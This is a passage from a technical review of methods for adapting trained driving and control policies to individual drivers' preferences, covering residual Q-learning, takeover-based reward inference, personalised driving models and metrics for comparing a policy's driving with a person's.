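Fusion has another weakness. Each set of values assumes that the car will follow that set's own policy from the next step on, and it won't. Li, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Q-Learning*, look for the policy that is best for the combined reward

ωr + S,

where r is the task reward, S is the preference reward and ω is the weight on the task. They assume that S is available and r is not, so the method has to get the information in r from the task policy.

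This works if the task policy is a maximum-entropy policy, one trained to earn reward while keeping its choices as varied as it can afford. Its probabilities then follow the same formula as before,

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s),

with α as the temperature and Z(s) as the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), with V(s) = α log Z(s).

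V(s) is the value of being in situation s, whatever action follows. The probabilities show how much better one action is than another. For example, if α is 1 and two actions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the first is better by log 2, or about 0.69 points of return.

Q is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next situation, so on average

α log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Adding this up over a whole trip, with later steps discounted, makes the values cancel in pairs. Each situation's value enters once with a plus sign, as the place the car is going to, and once with a minus sign, as the place it is leaving. Only the starting value remains:

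Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ|sₜ) = Σ γᵗ rₜ − V(s₀).

The starting value doesn't depend on how the car drives, so driving that increases the left-hand side increases the task return by the same amount. The system can therefore maximise S + ωα log π without knowing r. Since α is usually unknown too, designers treat ω′ = ωα as a single setting and choose it by trial and error.

Li, Tang and colleagues reach the same result by learning only the difference, or residual, between the new values and the old. With Q_R = Q_new − ωQ, the task reward drops out of the learning rule:

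Q_R(s,a) = S(s,a) + γ E[α̂ log Σ exp((Q_R(s′,a′) + ω′ log π(a′|s′)) / α̂)].

The sum runs over the actions a′ available in the next situation, and α̂ is the new policy's temperature. That policy is

π_new(a|s) ∝ exp((Q_R(s,a) + ω′ log π(a|s)) / α̂).

With ω′ and α̂ both equal to 1, this multiplies each of the task policy's probabilities by exp(Q_R). If moving right is worth 2 extra points to the user and the other two actions none, the probability of moving right rises from 0.1 to 0.45, while the others fall from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.37 and 0.18. Unlike fusion, the method computes Q_R for the adapted policy's own future driving. But it still maximises a weighted sum, so it sets no limit on the task loss.

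### When the probabilities mislead

Suppose ordinary reinforcement learning has produced a task policy that takes its best action with probability 0.98 and each of two others with probability 0.01. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.02, −4.6 and −4.6. One alternative might move the car into a slightly slower lane and the other might cause a collision, but the method would treat them as equally bad. If the policy gives an action a probability of zero, the logarithm is minus infinity, and no preference could make the car take that action.

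An imitation policy has the opposite problem because its probabilities reflect what drivers usually do. The method treats this as what the task requires, so it again counts any habit the recorded drivers share as part of the goal. A task policy's probabilities are also unreliable in situations that were rare in training, and a new preference may well lead the car into such situations.

### Inferring the added reward from takeovers

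Residual Q-learning requires somebody to write down the reward that is added to the task reward to represent a person's preferences. *MEREQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) infers this added reward from the moments when the person takes over control from the policy. It models the person's full reward as r + θ·f, where r is the task reward and θ·f is a weighted sum of features, and learns only the weights θ. If the task policy already handles speed and collisions the way the person wants, the system doesn't have to learn those preferences again.

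1. The current policy drives while the person watches and takes over whenever they dislike what it does.
2. The system adjusts the weights by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, comparing the person's driving with the policy's own driving in a simulator.
3. Residual Q-learning updates the policy for the new weights.
4. The system repeats the second and third steps until the weights settle, then collects more takeovers. It stops when the person drives less than a chosen share of the time.

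The method also learns from the stretches between takeovers. It counts the early part of each stretch as driving the person approved of and leaves out the last part, which presumably led to the takeover. On the motorway, this made the learning steadier but didn't reduce the amount of human driving needed.

The motorway policy was free to use any lane, and the desired behaviour was to keep right. Chen, Tang and colleagues counted how many steps the supervisor had to drive before takeovers fell below 5% of all steps:

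| Supervisor | Learning only the added reward | Learning the whole reward, same starting policy | Learning the whole reward, random starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 2,252 | 4,330 | 4,363 |
| Person | 654 | 1,270 | 2,482 |

Learning only the difference roughly halved the supervisor's work. For the person, 654 steps is about 16 full trips of 40 steps each, which is a lot to ask for one lane preference. Each method had only three trials with a person, who was told to keep the car in the right-hand lane if possible. The experiment therefore shows that the method can learn an assigned rule with less effort, but it doesn't show that the method can learn a person's own preference.

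The motorway results count takeovers but don't include the adapted policy's speed or collisions. The reward used for the program gave 0.5 per step for being in the right lane and 0.4 for driving at full speed, so a car crawling in the right lane would earn more than one going at full speed in the left. A supervisor with this reward could be content, and so rarely take over, even if the policy did much worse on the original task.

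### Changing a racing policy while it drives

Retraining takes time, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Residual-MPPI*, avoid it by adapting the policy's actions on the road. Their method has a model that predicts how the car will move, and it repeats four steps:

1. The task policy proposes a sequence of actions for the next few moments.
2. The planner makes many slightly altered copies of this sequence and predicts where each one would lead.
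3. It scores every copy by adding up S + ω′ log π over the predicted steps.
4. It averages the copies, giving far more weight to those with high scores, and carries out the first action.

The researchers tested the method on GT Sophy 1.0, a policy that had beaten the best human players of the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. GT Sophy often cuts across the grass, which is safe in the game but would be dangerous on a real track. The researchers added a penalty for leaving the course. They had the policy network but could not use its value function directly.

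| Policy | Lap time (seconds) | Steps off course |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy 1.0 | 117.77 | 93.13 |
| With planning | 123.34 | 9.03 |
| With planning, after improving the motion model | 122.93 | 4.43 |
| Retrained by residual Q-learning for 80,000 laps | 130.00 | 0.87 |

The better planner increased lap time by 4.4% and reduced steps off course by 95%. It needed about 2,100 laps of data, nearly all of it to train the motion model. After 2,000 laps, the retrained policy couldn't yet finish a lap, and after 80,000 it was safer but much slower. This is the strongest result for adapting a policy whose reward is unknown, because the original policy was excellent and the task was hard. But the added goal was a safety rule that every driver might share, and the 4.4% resulted from the choice of ω′ rather than from a limit set beforehand.

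Planners without the log-probabilities failed at the first corner. One scored its plans only by the penalty for leaving the course, which a car can avoid completely by standing still. Another also used a task reward, but its plans didn't extend far enough ahead. Log-probabilities help because of the cancelling sum. When a plan stops after a few steps, the value of the last situation is not cancelled, so the score includes how good a position the car ends up in. A planner that adds up only rewards leaves this out, and may enter a corner too fast to get round it.

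The log-probability term mattered less on easier problems. In three of four tests with simulated robots, the planner did about as well without it, probably because its plans began as small changes to the task policy's actions.

### What goes wrong when the assumption fails

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, bring the same idea to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of first learning the value of each action. They train the new policy on the reward

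S + ω′ log π − α̂ log π_new.

If ω′ and α̂ both equal some number β, this becomes S − β log(π_new/π), which is on average the preference reward minus β times the KL divergence from the task policy. Developers often use this penalty when adapting a trained model, including language models, and usually explain it as a way to keep the new policy close to the old one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues show that if the task policy is a maximum-entropy policy with α = β, the penalty also has the same effect as adding the unknown task reward to S with a weight of 1.

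They tested the method on three simulated robots, not on driving or racing. Adding the task return and the preference reward gives the total that the method tries to maximise:

| Robot and added preference | Task return, before and after | Preference reward, before and after | Total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, keep one hind-leg joint straighter | 5,897 → 5,845 | −540 → −356 | 5,357 → 5,488 |
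| Hopper, jump higher | 3,689 → 2,952 | 1,444 → 1,450 | 5,134 → 4,401 |
| Ant, also move sideways | 4,581 → 1,341 | 294 → 4,227 | 4,875 → 5,568 |

The hopper lost 20% of its task return and gained almost nothing. Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a large mismatch between the task policy and the theory's assumptions. One likely cause of the mismatch is that the policy's actions had the same spread in every situation, which made training more stable. With a fixed spread, the log-probability depends only on how far an action is from the usual one. Drifting half a metre on a motorway would then seem equally bad whether the road was empty or there was a lorry alongside.

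The ant lost 71% of its task return, but it counts as a success because its total went up. A limit of even 50% on that loss would have ruled the policy out. The result also required ω′ to be 100 times larger than the theory recommends. With the recommended value, the ant's total was 4,019, lower than before adaptation. The log-probabilities of a policy trained in practice may not be on the right scale, so choosing ω′ requires running the adapted policy and measuring how much task return it loses.

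### Moving gradually from the task to the player

*Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents ALIGN-GAP, a method for making game-playing policies play like particular people, such as a cautious beginner or someone who collects every star. The method starts with a policy trained to score highly and uses only ten recorded games in the desired style. It uses the task reward at the start of adaptation, then phases it out.

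It first trains a network to give higher scores to stretches of the player's games than to stretches of the policy's, using the Bradley-Terry model. It then subtracts the score that the original policy's actions would have received in the same situations. Habits that the policy already shares with the player earn about zero, so training concentrates on the differences. Finally, it trains the policy on

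(1 − w) × task reward + w × style score,

with w rising from 0 to 1 over a million steps.

The gradual change prevents the policy from forgetting skills it still needs. In one test, a simulated cheetah started with a policy that already ran well, earning a return of 103, and had to imitate a fast runner with a return of 105. Its return fell to about zero when it switched straight to the uncorrected style score, but ended at about 104 with ALIGN-GAP.

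By the end, however, w is 1 and the task reward has no weight. When the same cheetah imitated a player with no interest in moving forward, its return fell from 103 to about 1. In Pac-Man, imitating one low-scoring style reduced the score from 2,252 to about 280. Liu, Fu and colleagues count both as successes because they measure how close the policy's return comes to the player's. They point out that two players can earn similar returns with different styles, so they also scored the robots with each player's own reward. On that measure, ALIGN-GAP came closest in 10 of 12 tests.

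The robots' "players" were trained policies with different reward weights, so these tests provide little evidence about real people. For a game opponent that should feel like a beginner, a large drop in score may be what the designer wants. A car needs a different stopping point, so its designers could raise w over a series of test trips and stop as soon as the task return has fallen by the allowed loss.

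## How can one model serve many different drivers?

A manufacturer that adapts the task policy separately for each customer has to train, test and store many policies. It can instead train one shared model with an extra input that describes the driver, so the same network drives differently for different people.

### What a model gains by telling drivers apart

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, work out how much that extra input can be worth. They study language-model agents, which might plan a day in Tokyo around museums for one user and anime for another, but the argument holds for any choice between two ways of doing a task. Let z be the probability that a given person prefers the first way. A user-blind policy has to choose the same way for everybody, so the largest share of people it can satisfy is

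V_blind = max(E[z], 1 − E[z]),

where E is the average over people. A user-aware policy can choose separately for each person:

V_aware = E[max(z, 1 − z)].

Suppose half of all drivers prefer the left lane with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The blind policy can't tell the two groups apart, so it matches a driver's preference 50% of the time on average, whichever lane it picks. The aware policy takes the left lane for the first group and the right lane for the second, and matches the preference 90% of the time.

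The aware policy never does worse, because each person's better option is at least as good for them as whatever the blind policy picked for everybody. The gain is

E[|z − ½|] − |E[z] − ½|,

which is 0.4 in this example. It is zero when everyone leans the same way. If one group preferred the left lane with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6, both policies would always go left and satisfy 75%. Drivers can therefore differ a good deal without personalisation helping, at least when there are only two options.

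The result assumes that the policy knows each person's preference, and mistakes can eliminate the gain. Suppose 80% of drivers belong to the left-lane group. A blind policy that always goes left satisfies 74% of drivers. A policy that guesses each driver's group correctly with probability p satisfies a fraction 0.1 + 0.8p, which exceeds 74% only if p is above 0.8. If it misjudges one driver in four, it satisfies only 70%, fewer than the blind policy.

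Training can also obscure differences between people's preferences. Two of the driving systems below use group-relative training, in which the model makes several attempts at a task and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Suppose a strict passenger scores two rides 3 and 5, and a generous one scores two rides 7 and 9. The pooled average is 6, so the strict passenger's favourite ride counts as a failure and the generous passenger's less-liked ride counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues reduce this error by comparing each new score with a running record of that user's scores, and by scoring task quality separately from preference.

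### Four weights

A driver can be described by how much they care about each of a few qualities. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz use four: aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. A vision network compresses a front-camera image, with every pixel labelled by type of object, to 128 numbers. A smaller network takes these numbers, the driver's weights for the four qualities, the car's motion, the speed limit and the next point on the route, and sets the steering and the throttle or brake ten times a second.

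The policy is trained without human driving data, for a million steps in CARLA, a city-driving simulator. It receives a fixed reward for driving competently and a separate weighted reward for each quality. The weights change at random from trip to trip, and the system also reuses old experience under different weights, so one network learns to handle every mixture of weights.

The weights change how the car drives. Over 480 test trips, raising the weight on speed made the car faster, while raising the weight on comfort made it slower and smoother (p < 0.001 for each). On one right turn, sideways acceleration peaked at 4.2 m/s² with all the weight on aggressiveness, and was 0.9 m/s² with all of it on comfort.

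The car doesn't drive well, though. It completed an average of 57% of the distance on seven routes of 300 to 800 metres, and the task ignores traffic lights. Surmann and colleagues didn't test a version without style weights, so it's unclear whether personalisation caused the poor driving.

Drivers can also adjust only the preferences that the designers wrote rewards for. The aggressiveness term rewards hard acceleration and quick turning, so a driver who thinks assertive driving means keeping a short gap has no weight to raise for that. And because the system maximises a weighted sum of the rewards, there may be good compromises that no choice of weights produces.

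### One slider

*STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the description to a single number, which the driver sets with a slider from −1 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive). Its network is a transformer, the type behind most language models, and it learns by copying human driving. During training, an extra module summarises what the human did in each situation as a style value and a set of hidden numbers for everything else that varies, such as small steering corrections on a roundabout. On the road, the slider supplies the style value and the hidden numbers are fixed at zero.

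The researchers train the style value to represent aggressiveness, using the Bradley-Terry model on pairs of actions. A scoring rule, rather than a person, decides which action in each pair is more aggressive. The score rises with speed and throttle. When another vehicle is within 20 metres, it also rises with closeness to that vehicle and distance from the lane line. The data came from people driving in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, who were told to vary their style.

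At low settings the car waits behind slower traffic, and at high settings it overtakes. Liu, Liu and colleagues measured how much of the route each method completed safely in 20 random road layouts:

| Method | Route completed |
|---|---|
| Slider plus hidden numbers | 92.1% |
| Hidden numbers, no style control | 83.4% |
| Three style labels plus hidden numbers | 78.6% |
| Slider without hidden numbers | 62.1% |
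| Plain copying | 51.0% |

The hidden numbers make the biggest difference. Without them, the network can still account for how aggressively people drove, but it has to average over all the other ways they differed in the same situation. The slider's 13.5-point lead over labels is less certain, because results varied so much between layouts that the lead is only about 1.7 standard errors.

The slider also tracked changes in a human driver's style more closely than the labels did. But this test favoured the slider, because its own style module had measured the human's style.

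A single number can't describe a driver who likes both high speeds and long gaps, because the rule treats speed and closeness as the same quality. The same setting can also feel different from one scene to the next. Liu, Liu and colleagues mention a value that gives full acceleration when setting off but a slow turn at a junction, so a driver might have to keep adjusting the slider.

### A profile and an instruction

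*Drive My Way* combines a long-term profile of the driver with short-term instructions, such as "I'm late for work". It builds on SimLingo, a model that plans the car's path from a camera image and text, by adding a component that adjusts speed and steering to suit the driver.

Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving, then drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. One network turns a questionnaire into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a stretch of driving. Training makes the two lists similar when they come from the same person and different otherwise. The first network can then use a questionnaire alone to produce a profile that should reflect how that person drives.

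The driving policy then learns by group-relative training, with more reward the closer its action is to what the driver did. So that the policy doesn't ignore the profile, it also practises with the profile of the least similar driver, and the target action is scaled by the ratio of the two drivers' averages. (The published formula has this ratio upside down, which would set a cautious driver a bolder target than the bold driver's own action. It is presumably a misprint.)

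For instructions, the language model GPT-5 proposes how to weight safety, efficiency and comfort in each scenario, and experts check the proposals. The researchers compared the result with SimLingo and with a policy modelled on *StyleDrive* (2025), which reduces every instruction to one of three labels. A test trip ended at the first collision.

| Policy | Speed in m/s, aggressive and conservative | Success rate, aggressive and conservative |
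|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 7.66, 7.21 | 65.8%, 65.6% |
| Three labels | 7.23, 6.82 | 60.9%, 62.0% |
| *Drive My Way*, fixed reward weights | 7.86, 7.75 | 71.0%, 71.1% |
| *Drive My Way*, weights set by the instruction | 7.72, 6.18 | 67.4%, 71.6% |

With fixed weights, the car drove at nearly the same speed whatever the instruction. Letting the instruction set the weights made the driving styles clearly different, but lowered the success rate by about four points when the passenger asked for aggressive driving. Both versions beat SimLingo, but the researchers think this is because they added a safety reward. If so, personalisation didn't cause the improvement.

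Five evaluators also watched clips and rated how well each policy followed its instructions. They rated *Drive My Way* highest throughout, but their own tastes seem to have affected the scores. In every scenario and for every policy, two evaluators gave their highest scores to conservative driving, two to aggressive driving, and one to neutral driving. This is to be expected, since the rating criteria included comfort and perceived safety.

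### Two familiar drivers and two new ones

The researchers tested the profiles separately, training the policy on 25 of the 30 drivers and holding back five. They grouped the drivers by their recordings, let the policy drive with one person's profile, and counted how often its driving fell into that person's group. Ten evaluators also rated how similar the policy's driving was to the person's own, from 1 to 10. For comparison, the researchers ran a policy like the one Surmann and colleagues built, with weights calculated from each driver's recordings.

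| | Seen driver 1 | Seen driver 2 | New driver 3 | New driver 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right group, profile | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Right group, weights | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Similarity, profile | 8.7 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Similarity, weights | 5.1 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

Each driver had twelve test routes, so 0.92 is eleven routes out of twelve and 0.83 is ten. The gap between seen and new drivers is therefore one route per driver. That is encouraging, since the policy had no driving data from the new drivers, only their questionnaires. But ten out of twelve is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 98%, and two people can't represent everyone who might buy a car. Scores for six more drivers ranged from 0.67 to 1.00, a much wider spread than the gap between seen and new drivers.

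Matching a driver's group is also easier than matching the individual, because several people share a group. A questionnaire may be enough to tell cautious drivers from bold ones without revealing much else about each person, and the model will drive the same way for two people who give the same answers. The comparison with weights doesn't show how much a profile helps either, because the two policies also differ in their vision, size and training.

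### Fine-tuning towards a style

Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train one general model on a large amount of driving data, then adjust a copy towards a particular driving style. They give the model no description of the driver. A manufacturer would need one copy per style, but every copy would share the expensive first stage.

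Their diffusion model starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a path for the next four seconds. It is guided by camera images, laser scans and the car's recent motion. The general training stage used up to six million samples from the carmaker Li Auto, while the style stage used only 3,835 clips, all chosen for aggressive driving.

The "human feedback" is indirect. The researchers sorted moments when drivers took over from the car into six classes, such as "too conservative". They used these to find the kinds of scene where driving style matters, such as overtaking in the opposite lane. In each training scene, the model proposes eight paths, and a path earns more reward the closer it is to the one the aggressive human driver took. Group-relative training then favours the paths with higher rewards. Another term in the training objective rewards the model for keeping its original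 behaviour, so that it can still drive normally.

Five professional annotators compared the adjusted model with the original on the 199 clips where the original's style was furthest from the target. They judged the adjusted model better or equal in 75.2% of cases, against 65.3% for a model that copied the same clips. "Better or equal" is a generous measure, because an unchanged model would tie every time and score 100%.

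On clips of normal driving, the average error of the model's proposed paths fell by 13%, while copying raised it by 18%. But the error of the closest proposal rose by 59%, because the model proposed a narrower range of paths. Weakening the term that preserves the original behaviour brought the average proposal closer to the aggressive driver's path, but narrowed the range further.

None of these results measures safety. The paper reports a score of 94 out of 100 on NavSim, a benchmark that covers collisions, progress and comfort, but for a version trained without Li Auto data and so without aggressive fine-tuning. It gives no collision figures for the aggressive version, and these matter more than the style ratings because that version was trained to overtake more.

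### Labels or individual profiles?

A label such as "aggressive" lets a manufacturer pool clips from many people, so no one driver has to supply much data. Drivers can also easily choose a label from a menu. But the label ignores differences between people who share it, and adding more labels doesn't necessarily capture them. *StyleDrive* uses three levels because finer ones tended to overlap.

A label such as "aggressive" also means different things to different people. In the emergency-braking scenarios of *Drive My Way*, seen driver 1's profile produced an average speed of 8.06 m/s with no instruction. Seen driver 2's profile produced 4.61 m/s with no instruction and only 4.97 m/s with an instruction to drive aggressively. A single "aggressive" mode would be either far too fast for driver 2 or slower than driver 1's normal driving. It could also be riskier for one than for the other. The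 same instruction cut driver 1's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, from 95.1 to 84.0, but cut driver 2's only from 98.6 to 96.7.

A profile can keep such differences, and *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) even treats every driver as having their own style. To learn how profiles relate to driving, the model first needs data from many people, each with a known identity. A profile is also hard to correct. A driver who finds the driving too cautious can move a slider, but can't sensibly edit a list of numbers that a network has produced from a questionnaire. Spoken instructions partly solve this because they adjust the driving relative to the style set by the profile.

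A profile can also describe the car and the driving conditions instead of the driver. For *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) collected 975 hours of everyday driving from 465 people in 115 vehicle models, and tested whether a network could recognise drivers who weren't in its training data. Networks that learned from the cars' motion scored 0.935, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while standard summary statistics scored 0.707. When the test compared only drives in the same vehicle model and similar traffic, the networks could still tell drivers apart, but the statistics did hardly better than chance, so much of what they had picked up was evidently the car and the conditions.

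Networks given only video recognised drivers about as well as those given motion data, but largely by recognising their routes. A profile learned that way would describe where someone usually drives, so it would be useless on unfamiliar routes. Even a profile based only on motion may capture habits the driver doesn't care about, such as a slight wobble in the steering.

### A driver the model has never met

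Most new drivers will supply little data. Wang, Li and Zhou recorded drivers on everyday trips, and half of them had less than about 20 minutes of data with the vehicle moving. Their benchmark includes recognition tests that use as little as one minute of data.

With so little evidence, it makes sense to start with what most people prefer. Suppose again that 80% of drivers prefer the left lane, and that those who prefer the right lane are 1.5 times as likely as the others to keep right on any given occasion. The odds start at 4 to 1 against a driver preferring the right lane. If the observations are independent, seeing the driver keep right three times multiplies the odds of a right-lane preference by only 3.4, so the car should stay with the majority's lane. A fourth observation raises the multiplier to 5.1, which is enough to reverse the odds, and the car should then switch. A questionnaire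 improves the starting odds before the person has driven.

A system can learn a driver's preferences more quickly by asking for corrections than by waiting for evidence. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) lets a user watch the current behaviour and ask for more or less of a named quality. For lane changes, the qualities were how sharply the car steers and how far away the following car is when the lane change starts. The builder first ranks about 200 clips by these qualities, and the system learns from the rankings to score any lane change. It then searches for the user's preferred score on each quality by halving the range of possible scores after each answer, so three answers narrow it to an eighth of its original size.

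In tests with simulated users, the better of their two methods needed three or four rounds of feedback on average to reach the desired lane change, compared with about 162 for learning from pairwise comparisons. The comparison slightly favors their method because the builder had already defined and ranked the qualities, though every later user benefits from that work. The simulated users also knew exactly what they wanted and never contradicted themselves.

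Both of Guan and colleagues' methods failed more often when the target was close to an extreme, such as very soft or very reckless movement. *VISTA-DZ* (2026), which predicts whether a driver will stop or go at a changing traffic light, describes a similar problem with meta-learning, a way of training models to adapt from a few examples. Meta-learning helps with new drivers in general, but much less with those whose habits lie outside the training population. A shared model has the least data about these unusual drivers, who would gain the most from a car that adapts to them.

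## How is a personalised policy compared with the person it copies?

Suppose a driver gives a car company an hour of driving recordings and gets back a policy that should drive the same way. Researchers have at least six ways to measure how closely the policy's driving matches the driver's, and a policy can do well on one and badly on another.

### Comparing paths and choices

The simplest measure is the distance between trajectories. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy predicts the car's positions over the next few seconds. The average displacement error is the average distance between these predictions and the driver's actual positions at the same times. A driver who cares about lanes would consider being in the wrong lane worse than being slightly late, but this measure can rank the two the other way round. At 30 metres per second, a policy that follows the driver's path exactly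 but half a second late is 15 metres off, while one that spends the whole time in the wrong lane is off by only about 3.5 metres.

If a policy outputs probabilities, researchers can instead use its likelihood, the probability it gave to what the person actually did. Suppose a driver chooses the right lane on seven occasions out of ten. One policy gives that lane a probability of 70% each time, and another gives it 99%. Both policies' best guesses are correct seven times out of ten. But the average natural logarithm of the likelihood is −0.61 for the 70% policy and −1.39 for the 99% policy, because the overconfident policy gave the driver's actual choice a probability of only 1% on the other three occasions. Morales and Ferreri's rank score and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient also test choices, but they evaluate a learned reward, not the driving that results from it.

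Likelihood and prediction error can give different results. Using the recordings in *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou gave prediction models a small sample of each new driver's data. Likelihood improved in every training run, though for only 55% of the new drivers. The error in predicted acceleration and path curvature fell by only 0.18% on average, with a margin of error that included zero. The driver's data changed the spread of the predictions but hardly moved their centre.

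Likelihood is also unreliable, because a few badly predicted moments can dominate the average. In an early trial by Wang, Li and Zhou, where the test recordings changed from run to run, personalisation appeared to raise one model's log-likelihood by 1.16. On a fixed set of test recordings, the gain was 0.07.

### Comparing habits over many trips

A passenger probably doesn't need the car to copy any particular manoeuvre, as long as its overall driving style is right. Researchers can therefore compare features of whole trips, such as the average gap or the share of time in each lane. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) simulated 1,000 ten-second scenes 20 times for each model, and compared the rates of lane changes, hard braking and collisions with those of real drivers. Such differences are easy to understand, but they cover only the features researchers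 chose to measure, such as time in one lane for the simulated user in the policy-fusion experiments.

A policy can also match a driver's averages without driving the same way. Suppose a driver keeps a one-second gap in town and a three-second gap on the motorway, while the policy keeps two seconds everywhere. If the driver spends equal time on each, the average gaps are identical, but the policy's gap is always one second off the driver's.

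Comparing whole distributions reveals this difference. The 2017 study used KL divergence to compare the distributions of speed, acceleration, turn rate, jerk and closeness to a collision. To calculate it from recordings, researchers usually sort the values into bins. The divergence becomes infinite if any bin contains values from the driver but none from the policy. Adding a tiny amount to every bin avoids this, but the result then depends on the bins and the amount added.

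Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no bins. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two observations. A common choice is

k(x,y) = exp(−(x − y)²/(2σ²)),

which is 1 for identical observations and close to 0 for very different ones. The width σ sets how quickly similarity falls. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the formula in terms of average similarities:

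MMD² = (within the driver's data) + (within the policy's data) − 2 × (between the two).

In the example, the driver's gaps are 1 and 3 seconds, the policy's are both 2 seconds, and σ is 1. Two gaps have a similarity of 0.607 if they differ by one second and 0.135 if they differ by two.

- Within the driver's data, the average over all pairs, including each gap paired with itself, is (1 + 1 + 0.135 + 0.135)/4 = 0.568.
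- Within the policy's data, it is 1.
- Between the two, it is 0.607.

So MMD² is 0.568 + 1 − 1.213, or 0.355, and MMD is about 0.60. A policy that kept gaps of 1 and 3 would have an MMD of zero.

The name comes from an equivalent definition, which *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) credits to Gretton and colleagues. MMD is the largest difference between the two distributions in the average value of any function from a large family of smooth functions of the data. With the kernel above, it is zero only when the distributions are identical.

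The MMD depends heavily on the width σ. With σ = 10, every pair of gaps looks similar, and the MMD in the example drops from 0.60 to 0.009. A common rule sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of observations. Scores from studies that use different widths aren't comparable.

MMD also doesn't account for the situation in which the driver kept each gap. A policy that kept three seconds in town and one second on the motorway would have the same distribution of gaps as the driver, and so an MMD of zero, even though the driver did the reverse. Wang, Li and Zhou avoid this by measuring distances separately for each type of driving, such as car-following or curves. Adding driver information reduced their MMD from 0.430 to 0.422, a tiny improvement.

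### Classifiers and human judges

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise drivers from their recordings, then use it to identify which driver the policy is copying. This needs no list of features, but the classifier may rely on something other than driving, as the video network in *DriveDNA* did with routes. When the comparison used only drives in the same vehicle model and similar traffic, that network's score fell from 0.937 to 0.675 (0.5 is chance), while the best network based on the car's motion still scored 0.811. Better recognition also doesn't guarantee better prediction, since the representation that recognised drivers best made predictions of their driving slightly worse.

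A classifier can also score an exaggerated copy above an accurate one. Suppose it separates a driver who keeps a 1.2-second gap to the car ahead from one who keeps a 2.0-second gap. A policy that keeps a 0.5-second gap is further from the second driver than the first driver is, so a simple classifier will give it an even higher probability of being the first driver. Measuring the distance between the policy's gap and the first driver's would reveal the exaggeration.

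People can judge similarity directly. In *Towards human-compatible autonomous car* (2022), passengers on real roads said after each stage whether they thought a human or an AI had been driving, and the AI didn't pass as human. *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024) points out that the share of people who think a model is human is hard to interpret without the share who think a real human is. If 60% of judges think the policy is a person, that is a perfect result when 60% also think a real driver is a person, but a poor one when 90% do.

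However, driving like a particular person is harder than driving like a human in general. Judges can assess whether a policy drives like a particular person only if they know how that person drives, and their own tastes can affect what they report, as they did for the evaluators in *Drive My Way*.

### Why agreement with a recording can hide failure

Path distance and likelihood are usually open-loop measures, which compare the policy's outputs with recorded driving. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, so its actions affect the situations it faces next.

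Suppose a policy drifts sideways by 5 centimetres a second. In an open-loop test, every prediction starts from the driver's real position, so the error after four seconds is a harmless 20 centimetres. When the policy drives the car itself, its position is never reset and the drift accumulates. After 20 seconds the car is a metre off and over the lane line. No recorded driver was ever in that position, so the policy has not learned how to recover from it.

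Open-loop tests have another weakness as a measure of personal style, because each prediction starts from the driver's own speed and gap. A policy that encodes no preferences and just keeps the current speed will therefore seem to match the driver's preferences. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an extreme case in which a small network, given only the car's speed and acceleration and no view of the road, matched the best systems on one open-loop benchmark.

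Their own study compared published results for the same systems in both kinds of test. Across seven systems, path error was only weakly related to closed-loop driving score (a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would be perfect). The system with the lowest error, 0.73 metres, had the second-lowest driving score. An open-loop score that also covers collisions, progress and staying on the road correlated much more strongly with the closed-loop score, at 0.90 across eight systems. But one very cautious system ranked third on the open-loop score and only fifth in closed loop, where it lost points for driving too slowly.

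The problem also affects decisions about whether to release an update. *ContinualDrive* (2026) retrained a driving planner in 12 ways. Six of the new versions had lower average path error than the original, but all six drove worse in closed loop, though many of the declines were small enough to be due to chance. Ranking the 12 versions by path error put them in roughly the right order but didn't show which ones improved on the original.

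*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop tests penalise reasonable alternatives and leave out how other road users react. It says closed-loop results need checking too, because they depend on the simulator and on the controller that turns a planned path into steering.

### Person2Drive and its ten indicators

The most thorough attempt to measure personal match in closed loop is the Person2Drive benchmark, which Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Driving with A Thousand Faces*. People drove in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel, pedals, mirrors and a navigation map. Each person drove the same one-kilometre routes several times, so the researchers could compare a driver's runs with each other as well as with other people's. The first version, from February 2026, had 30 drivers. The dataset now has 55 hours of driving from 50 drivers on four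 routes, or a little over an hour per driver.

Dong and colleagues calculated many indicators of driving style, such as acceleration, time to collision and lane changes per kilometre. They kept the ten that varied most between drivers, after adjusting each by the median for all drivers. The printed formula only subtracts the median, which leaves the spread unchanged, so a distance in centimetres would rank above the same distance in metres. Presumably they put the indicators on a common scale first. A large spread between drivers also doesn't mean that an indicator is stable for one driver, or that anyone cares about it.

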